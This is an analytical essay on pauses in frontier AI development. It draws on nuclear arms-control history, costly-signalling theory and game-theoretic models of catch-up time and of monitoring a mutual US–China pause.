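Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. He extended the halt several times, to about 19 months in all, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. President Reagan's government was modernizing its arsenal, and some officials believed the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before it stopped. Reagan concluded that the United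 States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want reciprocation to choose steps that are "difficult to reverse and sufficiently costly". Such a step might not have helped Gorbachev. If Reagan wanted to test for his own reasons, he would probably have kept testing even if the Soviet Union had blown up its test site. In the worked example, irreversibility raises the chance of reciprocation only among rivals who would like to stop but doubt the other side.

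In 1991 the American and Soviet governments did want the same thing. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and cut many of its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the combined effect "real disarmament at lightning speed".

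Washington and Moscow could have reversed parts of the nuclear cuts they announced in 1991 and 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* notes that the commitments were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* reports that the United States put a significant share of its warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles into storage and did not decide to retire them until 2010. It also finds that Moscow's reasons for agreeing closely matched Washington's. A reversible offer can thus succeed when the rival already has a reason to accept it, but 1991 was an unusual case because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

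Statistical evidence is less favorable to Osgood. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff scored the reported actions of the United States and the Soviet Union toward each other for every month from 1948 to 1989. Soviet behavior became more cooperative when Gorbachev took power, but his arms control initiatives had no detectable effect beyond that. But this test measures Soviet conduct, while Osgood's claim is about how the other side responds. Soviet behavior also tended to improve in months when American behavior did, as one would expect if the two sides reciprocated. A correlation within the same month can't show who moved first, though.

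### What a trial pause can teach

Even a pause that no rival matches may be worthwhile if people learn something useful from it. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026 showed that a company could stop training its most capable models and then resume. Outsiders learned little from it about what a pause costs or whether they could monitor one. They learned almost nothing about how a rival would respond, because OpenAI had not asked competitors to match the halt.

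A developer could design a pause to answer these questions by announcing what it was stopping and for how long, letting outside evaluators watch its computing systems, and publishing the cost afterward. Bidgood and Revill recommend similar practices to governments, such as discussing a step privately with rivals before announcing it, so that the rivals are less likely to dismiss it as propaganda.

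A short trial can still mislead, because it may end before a rival has had time to respond. In response to Gorbachev's moratorium, the United States offered to let Soviet experts measure an American test, but the two countries did not visit each other's test sites until January 1988, 11 months after the moratorium had ended. A developer that waited two weeks for a reply might wrongly conclude that none would come. A good response to a small step may also not carry over to larger ones. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that GRIT cannot ensure good behavior on bigger issues, where each side has more to gain by cheating. A rival might match a two-week pause and then refuse to delay its largest training run.

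Developers and regulators most want to know how much safer a pause makes the models that follow it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its compute between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In his scenario, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the acceptable risk without added protection. If the developer paused and put all its compute into safety research, it would halve the risk every 2.9 months and need at least 17.2 months to reach the acceptable level. It has at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take over 34 months, so even a 30-month pause would be too short.

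Gan's figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A brief trial pause would probably not provide that measurement, because at his assumed rate, two weeks of work with all of a developer's compute would reduce the danger by about 10%, and no existing test could reliably detect a change that small.

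### When a failed pause discredits the next one

The worked example assumes that an unanswered pause leads to a loss of 2 and changes nothing else. But a party may end its pause as soon as it comes under pressure, and its rivals may remember that. In 1985 many officials in Reagan's government recalled how abruptly the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Bidgood and Revill, citing the memoirs of Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, write that these officials were determined "never to be taken in again".

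Suppose a failed reversible pause reduces the chance that a later irreversible step will work from 75% to 60%. Trying the pause first is then worth 6 instead of 14.4, and the party would do much better to start with the irreversible step, which is worth 16.

The damage from a collapsed pause need not be permanent or extend to every kind of pause. Kennedy himself offered another uninspected pause in 1963, though only on atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect from a distance. The 1961 collapse seems to have reduced trust in pauses that others couldn't check more than trust in pauses generally. AI developers have so far offered mainly pauses that others can't check, and some observers gave no weight to their promises after Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause.

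### The jump on resumption

In 2023, critics of a pause warned that it could make AI progress more abrupt, because they expected chips to keep improving while training stopped. If computing performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years. Once a government lifted the pause, developers could train a far stronger model in one step, without the intermediate models in which they could have found problems earlier.

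This estimate counts only improvements in chips, but leading developers also buy more of them. In Gan's scenario, a developer's total compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. The table applies both growth rates to pauses of different lengths, assuming the developer keeps buying chips and returns the same share of them to research.

| Length of pause | Growth from better chips alone | Growth in total compute | Research speed on resumption |
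|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 5% | 3% faster |
| Six months | 15% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| One year | 32% | 4 times | 2 times |
| Two years | 74% | 16 times | 4 times |

The jump in capability when development resumes is negligible after pauses as short as those of 2026. After a pause of a year or more, it is a serious objection, and better algorithms would make the jump larger. The danger is that the developer would catch up too quickly to notice problems along the way. It would not end up further ahead than if it had never paused, since it would have had the same chips anyway.

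Gan describes a way to avoid this. After a one-year pause, the developer could use an eighth of its compute for research on stronger models instead of half. It would then progress at the same pace as without the pause, one year late, and could use the rest of its compute for safety or customers. But someone would have to hold it to that smaller share just when it was most eager to catch up, and nobody has that power if executives can end the pause whenever they choose. A developer could instead stop buying chips during the pause, but it would need longer to catch up, so the pause would no longer be a small sacrifice.

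The 2023 critics also argued that safety researchers would learn little if they could study nothing stronger than GPT-4, which the critics considered fairly well behaved already. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument, because they involved agents far more capable than GPT-4, and researchers confined to GPT-4 could hardly have observed them. But the incidents also undercut the critics' confidence that safety was keeping up. A pause today would leave researchers with models that misbehave in serious ways, so they would have much more to study than in 2023.

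### Pauses that outlast their purpose

Other critics in 2023 had the opposite worry, that a temporary pause would never end. If a government allowed training to resume only once developers had proved their models safe, it might wait decades, because nobody knows how to prove that. Fear of a jump would give it another reason to keep the pause. One essay estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

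The essay's main precedent was Germany, which shut several nuclear reactors in 2011 under a moratorium meant to last three months. It never restarted them and closed its last plants in 2023. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 had only postponed the closures, so the moratorium returned it to an earlier policy. By contrast, biologists who suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them fairly soon, under new safety rules.

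A pause is reversible in practice only if the party can end it when it wants to. Suppose that, in the worked example, getting stuck in the pause has a cost of 40. A 10% chance of getting stuck would then raise the expected cost of an unanswered pause from 2 to 5.8 and the break-even chance from about 6% to 16%. With a 50% chance of getting stuck, the break-even chance would be 41%.

OpenAI ended each of its 2026 pauses within weeks, but the critics were worried about laws, which are harder to reverse than a company's decision. A government could reduce the risk by writing an end date into the law, but rivals might then wait for the date to pass.

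## Whether rivals should believe a pause that can end in weeks

A company that can easily end a pause can also easily fake one, by stopping only until its rivals relax. For the first few weeks, a fake pause would look much like a sincere one. Rivals therefore need some way to tell whether the company is sincere, a problem that political scientists have long studied in relations between states.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

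*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money at the start that they cannot recover, for example on mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

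Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two kinds of cost differ in when the party incurs them and in whether its later conduct matters. Combining these two features gives four kinds of cost. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of cost | When the party pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, whatever it does later | Destroying chips |
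| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A contract with a penalty for resuming early |
| Installment | Later, whether or not rivals respond | Revenue lost in each week of a pause |
| Reducible | At the start, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that it gets back when the agreed pause ends |

A developer that pauses is mostly promising to keep making sacrifices, and Quek notes that the sender of such a signal may stop making them. The developer may therefore also need to tie its hands, which a published pledge does only if breaking it would hurt the developer. Anthropic lost some trust when it dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, but the prospect of that loss did not stop it.

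In Quek's experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made a signal more believable only when they were high. The fourth kind, reducible costs, improved credibility even when low. A deposit might therefore persuade rivals more than a short pause that cost the same, though no AI developer appears to have offered one.

### Steps that an opportunist would refuse

A sacrifice makes a promise of restraint more believable to the extent that an opportunist would refuse to make that sacrifice. Its size alone is not enough, because a rich opportunist might give up as much as a sincere party. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that sacrifices can reassure a rival if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

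Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game and tested it in a laboratory. Two players choose whether to show restraint, first in an opening round and then in a main round. Neither knows whether the other is benign or an opportunist. These are the payoffs in the main round:

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
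| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other player shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| Neither shows restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player shows restraint | −1 | −1 |

A benign player does best when both hold back, and an opportunist does best by exploiting the other's restraint. The opening round has the same payoffs as the main round, multiplied by s to reflect its relative stakes. The chance that the other player is benign is t.

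An opportunist who cheats at once can expect 2ts. One who first imitates restraint and then cheats in the main round can expect (2t − 1)s + 2t, so it will cheat at once if s is at least 2t. A benign player can expect (3t − 1)s + 2t from opening with restraint and ts from refusing. If t is below one half, restraint in the opening round therefore separates the two types when:

2t ≤ s ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

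If each player thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is benign, restraint in the opening round is a credible sign of being benign only when that round's stakes are between 50% and 100% of the main round's. At a 10% chance, the range is 20% to 25%. An opportunist would imitate restraint if the stakes were smaller, and even a benign player would find the risk too great if they were larger.

A pause of a few weeks is probably far below this range. If the stakes grow in proportion to the length of a halt, and rivals are mainly worried about the next two years, a three-week pause puts only about 3% as much at stake as a two-year halt would. An opportunist would gladly give that up to make its rivals relax.

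Kydd concludes, optimistically, that some suitable opening step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. Yoder and Haynes found only partial support for this. Players learned most from restraint at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but even then they remained quite unsure of each other. Pairs of benign players often ended up competing, and cooperation was harder when they began with less trust.

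Kydd's own example was Mikhail Gorbachev. He argues that Gorbachev reassured the West by acting in ways an expansionist leader would not have. Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s fit this account better than his 19-month halt in nuclear testing, which had failed to persuade Reagan. An expansionist Soviet leader could easily have stopped testing for a while, but would have been much less willing to give up a military position in Europe.

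### How much a rival should change its mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. Let b be the rival's starting belief that a party is sincere, h the chance that a sincere party takes a certain step, and f the chance that an opportunist does. Then:

belief after the step = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The table uses invented figures and a rival who starts at even odds.

| Step | Chance that a sincere party takes it | Chance that an opportunist takes it | Belief in sincerity if the party takes it | Belief if the party refuses |
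|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pause | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Irreversible step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Irreversible step that also hurts a sincere party | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 44% |

A short pause raises a rival's belief in the company by only six points because most opportunists would pause too. A refusal would lower it by 25 points, so the rival learns more from a refusal than from a pause. In practice, a company may also refuse because it distrusts everyone else.

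The 90% figure makes irreversible steps look more convincing than they are, since few sincere companies would scrap their chips. If only 30% would, scrapping them raises a rival's belief that the company is sincere to 75%, and refusing to is weak evidence of bad intentions.

The rival's starting belief matters at least as much. A rival who sees a 10% chance that the other side is sincere would move only to about 13% after an easily reversed pause, and to 50% after an irreversible step that 90% of sincere parties would take. People may also not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments with the American public on the 2015 Iran deal, in which the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to update, so costly signals polarized opinion.

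Irreversible steps have another advantage that this calculation leaves out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which are actions that would make the promise difficult or impossible for the United States to break. The same distinction applies to a promise to stop development. A developer that has given up its chips cannot resume quickly even if a new chief executive wants to, so its rivals have less need to judge its motives. If the pause is reversible, rivals have to judge the motives of both the current leaders and whoever will be in charge next month.

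### Capability close at hand

When a party could resume quickly, rivals find its threats more believable but its promises less so. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied states that offered to limit their nuclear programs in return for concessions. Such a state has to convince the other side that it would build a bomb if refused, but not if it got what it wanted. As it moves closer to a bomb, the threat becomes more credible, but the state has to give up more to make the promise credible.

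Volpe studied South Korea, Japan and North Korea and found that states bargained best from a middle position, around the point where they could produce fissile material. According to New Books Network's summary of his book *Leveraging Latency* (2023), he later compared Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and concluded that more capacity to build weapons does not bring more bargaining power.

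A paused AI developer that can restart within days is well past any such middle position. Nobody doubts that it could resume, which might help it deter others from cheating, but it would need strong evidence to convince rivals that it won't. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Volpe's states were demanding something, while OpenAI and Anthropic asked for nothing in return for their 2026 pauses.

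Rivals may also be unable to see whether the work has stopped. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology with both problems, including cyber weapons and space weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems.

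One proposed criterion for whether outsiders can tell civilian from military uses is how fast a state can convert civilian equipment to military use, because a quick conversion leaves others little time to notice it. The time a paused AI developer needs to restart is a similar measure, and a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training within days.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less pessimistic about AI. He considers the compute used for frontier AI harder to monitor than ballistic missiles in fixed silos, which states can watch from a distance, but easier than biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Outsiders can easily find a large training cluster, but it may also run commercial products and intelligence work. To check whether a training run had exceeded a limit, a monitor might need records that would also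 reveal how the laboratory works and how fast the state could mobilize its chips.

Daley thinks two states might still accept limited monitoring in exchange for warning of each other's large training runs, as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If they do expect that, the leader has little reason to warn its rival.

### Reasons to give a pause some credit

A developer that pauses loses revenue and position every week, and those losses are sunk. In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described an early example. Anthropic had held back its Claude model until another company released a similarly capable product, and CSET classed the cost of the delay as an installment cost.

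Rivals can discourage insincere pauses by waiting before they respond. Suppose a company would gain 100 by deceiving its rivals and lose 4 for each week it paused. It would lose only 12 if the rivals responded after three weeks, but 104 if they waited 26 weeks, in which case it would do better not to pause. The weekly loss may be small, however, if the company keeps selling its products and uses the idle chips for other work, as OpenAI could in 2026.

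Continued compliance can also make a pause more believable. If each month were a separate test with the same chances as the cheap pause in the table, nine months would raise a rival's belief from 50% to about 91%. But an opportunist who has decided to wait a year will pass every monthly test until then, so the months aren't separate tests. The Soviet testing moratorium lasted almost three years and still ended with one day's notice. A record of compliance is more informative if it includes times when the party had a strong reason to resume and could have done so unnoticed.

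The best reply to doubts about such a pause is that rivals can believe it for as long as they can observe it. In 1963 Kennedy did not need to know whether the Soviet Union sincerely opposed atmospheric tests, because he would have known about the next one. Likewise, if a rival could see a training run restart six months before it could produce a dangerous capability, the rival would have time to respond, even if the other side had always meant to restart when it saw an advantage.

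A rival may not need much confidence to match a pause. With the payoffs in the earlier worked example, a reversible pause is worth making if there is at least about a 6% chance that the other side will hold back, while an irreversible step requires about a 57% chance. The cheap pause in the table leaves the rival 56% confident that the other side will hold back, which is ample for a matching pause but just short of enough for an irreversible step.

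The 6% figure assumes that the rival notices a restart quickly and loses only 2. If it found out late and lost 20, it would need 40% confidence to match the pause. Company announcements are too slow if others follow OpenAI, which announced its October restart three weeks late. A rival can therefore reasonably match a reversible pause when outsiders can see it, but such a pause is a poor reason to give up anything permanently.

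### Rival firms during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's broad halt lasted from September 20 to October 1. During that time, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced a new frontier model on September 30 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). xAI had released Grok 4.6 on August 12 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*), when some of OpenAI's work was still on hold after the July incident.

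These releases are weak evidence that competitors disbelieved OpenAI or took advantage of its halt. Developers normally test a model for weeks or months after training it, so Anthropic and Google had probably done most of the work on their models before September 20. OpenAI disclosed the halt only around September 25, three days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI also kept selling its models while training was stopped.

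OpenAI had not asked anyone to join it, so its competitors had no offer to accept or refuse. Anthropic decided to pause some training in August and to delay its next model in November, but it gave its own reasons for both, so neither decision shows reciprocation.

Decisions about new training runs would be better evidence than releases. A developer could offer to delay its next pretraining run by three months if two named competitors did the same, and all three could let outside evaluators watch. A refusal would then be informative. Rival firms can also make such an offer credible in ways that rival states cannot. They could sign a contract that a court would enforce, although competition law might restrict what they could agree to. They also share suppliers, investors and a pool of employees who move between them, and a restart would be harder to hide from these people than from a foreign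 government.

### Washington and Beijing

China had little reason to treat OpenAI's halt as American restraint, because other American companies kept working and the US government had promised nothing. President Trump said during his September summit with President Xi Jinping that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

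Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on September 26 that a new dialogue between the two governments would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages don't mention slowing down. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

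On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The two leaders were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

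The dialogue grew out of a summit in May, so it was not a response to OpenAI's September halt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The main American evaluation center cannot stop a release and works with companies by voluntary agreement. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. Even a sincere and costly American pause might therefore fail to influence Beijing if no Chinese agency could assess it and advise the leadership with authority.

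An earlier dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, doubts that either government would accept a pause. He asks whether Washington would agree to a freeze if it could not verify Beijing's compliance, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead. China might fully believe an American offer of a mutual freeze and still refuse it, because the freeze would preserve the American lead.

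Amir recommends measures that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as crisis communication and human control over lethal force. The incident channel is one such measure, since either government would want to know that an alarming event was an accident. Its creation would make sense if Washington and Beijing trusted each other too little for a pause, but it would make equal sense if neither wanted one. In that second case, a more credible signal from the other side would not have led to a pause.

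## How long a paused leader stays ahead

A mutual freeze would preserve the American lead in AI, but if only American developers stopped, Chinese developers would eventually catch up. In his November 2026 working paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan estimates how long either arrangement could last. He first considers a leader that halts alone, then two countries that both halt and watch each other for cheating.

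His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed would take 18 months to get from the first point to the second. Several of his inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group's median forecasts put the starting point between 2027 and 2030, so the model describes a pause a few years from now rather than the pauses of 2026.

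### Why a follower slows down

A follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader, whether by adopting the leader's algorithms, stealing its models, or training a model on its outputs (distillation). Gan calls this learning "diffusion" and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. A follower that is far behind has plenty to copy. Once the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and it closes the last of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

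Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap in capability and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower reaches its level after:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader pauses. The logarithm appears because diffusion closes a constant share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks.

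People usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Gan calls this the raw lead. For a follower that was keeping pace until the halt, the raw lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀), which gives:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and it rises with u. It reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, meaning diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. A follower six months behind then takes twelve months to catch up. The table shows this case, with the gap at the halt set to 100 units.

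| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. At its original speed, it would have closed the whole gap in six months.

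The model assumes the twelve months. The AI Futures Project had estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Gan chose a diffusion rate that fits a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up. For the catch-up to still take a year, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. The calculation shows how much diffusion the two estimates imply, but it is not evidence that either one is right.

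A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Since research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader can match that speed by using about 0.9% of its compute to develop stronger models, compared with 50% at full speed. If it used only 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. A leader that stayed close to 0.9% would keep its lead but end up with almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

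Governments could also try to slow the follower. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or its diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, which is an argument for better security at AI companies. Gan did not estimate what such measures would cost or whether they would work.

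### How growing compute shortens the response window

If both countries stop improving their models but keep buying chips, for instance to serve customers, the gap between their best models stays the same. But a follower that secretly resumes development can use all the compute it has accumulated. The table shows the effect when compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

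| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Speed of own research | Catch-up time, full model | Catch-up time, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The last column applies the formula above with a higher value of a and everything else unchanged. Its figures are close to those Gan simulated, so the result does not depend on the more elaborate parts of his model. Faster research shortens catch-up time less than proportionally because diffusion still closes the same share of the gap each month.

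An outsider who compared the two countries' models would see no change during those two years, but inspectors would end up with less than half as long to catch a cheat. If they needed ten months to discover a secret program, they would catch one that began at the start of the pause in time, but they would be more than a month late for one that began a year later.

Weapons programs often decay during a long halt, as American readiness for atmospheric tests did, so other countries tend to gain time to respond unless the state that halted maintains its plants. A paused AI program could decay too if its researchers left. But in Gan's scenario compute keeps growing throughout, and the model includes no loss of skill to offset that growth.

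The shrinking window depends on both countries continuing to buy chips at the old rate. If they also froze their stocks of compute, the follower's own research would be no faster after two years, and the catch-up time would stay at twelve months unless better algorithms shortened it. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, although a long pause might make chips less attractive to buy.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

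Gan models two countries' choices as a game to find out how long they would keep an agreement. Each country either pauses or advances, and the numbers below are each country's payoffs before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| What the country does | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the model, survival adds 1 to a country's payoff and sole strategic control adds 4. If both countries advance or both pause, they share control and each gets 2 for it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

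Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers cheating in time can resume its own program. The cheat then gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. A cheat that isn't caught gets 3.2, which is 2.2 more than in a race, while honest restraint yields 1.5 more than a race. Cheating is no better than restraint if its chance of success is at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%, so inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding the program in time.

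Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce about a cheating country. With w as the response window in months, cheating does not pay if:

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

With a twelve-month window, the monthly detection rate m has to be at least 0.032, which means inspectors could take up to 31 months on average to find a secret program. With a six-month window, they would have to be twice as fast.

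Each country also has to find the monitoring worth paying for. Gan sets the cost at 27m per country, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

The two limits meet when the response window is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, so the agreement cannot hold after that.

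The table shows how this date changes with the cost of monitoring and with the time the leader needs to restart after an alarm.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 months | 30.6 months | 25.4 months |
| Base case | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

The 31.8-month limit, unlike the others, comes from the scheduled end of the pause. Gan's countries agree to pause for 36 months, and a follower that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Monitoring the agreement would not yet have become too expensive. The limit is still little more than half of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*.

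Deterrence in this game is also weaker than most governments would want. If a country cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% with a twelve-month window, m would have to be about 0.19, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

In the base case, the leader is in a comfortable position because the follower depends heavily on copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* also covers followers that rely less on copying. A follower that is six months behind but keeps pace through its own research alone would catch up in 6.0 months. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. Both times are below 6.9 months, so the agreement could not hold even at the start.

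If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would need a window of only 3.4 months, so it could begin even with the follower that catches up in 4.4 months. By Gan's formula, it would then last only about five months.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, the one that cheats is ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is useless. If a cheat's advantage became decisive only after it had made as much progress as the leader would make in the first year at full speed, the agreement could hold for 12.4 months. If nine months of progress were enough, it could hold for 5.7 months, and if six were enough, it could not hold at all.

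Negotiators therefore face a difficulty whether the rivals are close together or far apart. Near equals have more reason to accept a freeze than rivals far apart, since neither would be locking in a large disadvantage, but they have the least time to catch each other cheating.

### The threat to resume

An easily reversed pause gives rivals little reason to believe that a developer is sincere. This matters less in Gan's game, because neither country is sincere and each would cheat if it expected to get away with it. They comply because monitoring might expose cheating, and the other country would then resume development, leaving the cheater no better off than in an open race. Each can respond this way because it can restart quickly.

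Restart time therefore directly affects how long the agreement lasts. In the base case, a two-month delay between the alarm and the restart cuts the limit from 18.9 months to 10.9. A government can easily take that long just to decide, as Kennedy did over atmospheric tests in 1961. If the leader had deleted its model weights and needed half a year to train them again, the agreement could never hold, because it would require a catch-up time of at least 12.9 months and catch-up time starts at 12.

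That example is unfair to deeper restraint, because it assumes that only the leader has given anything up. If both countries had to rebuild before they could advance, the follower's delay would count as well:

response window = follower's restart time + catch-up time − leader's restart time

If each side needs six months to rebuild, the delays cancel and the window is again twelve months, as long as inspectors can detect rebuilding as easily as training. This case, which Gan does not consider, suggests that a leader should avoid being slower to restart than its rival, and that two countries that both give up equipment need not lose any time to respond.

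A threat to resume deters cheating only if the country would carry it out. After discovering a secret program, a country can restart, which means a dangerous race, or keep waiting while the other pulls ahead. Restarting is better if:

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the value of the control the paused country would regain by restarting. Z is the value of sole control, χ is the country's share of it in a race, and p₂ is the chance of catastrophe when both countries advance. The right side is the added cost and risk of restarting. The cost of development is c, the cost of pausing is d, p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when only one country advances, and Y is the value of survival. In the base case the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the country does better by restarting.

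The condition fails if a race is too dangerous. With the other values unchanged, a country would rather wait than race once the chance of catastrophe from racing exceeds about 53%. A rival that understood this could cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

In Gan's own scenario, the leader's threat to answer a breakout is not credible at first because a race would be too dangerous. His simulations put the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 80%, compared with 40% in his game. With the simulated risks, the leader would not answer a breakout during the first 6.1 months of the pause, so the agreement would have to survive that period without a credible threat behind it. By the end of that period, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4.

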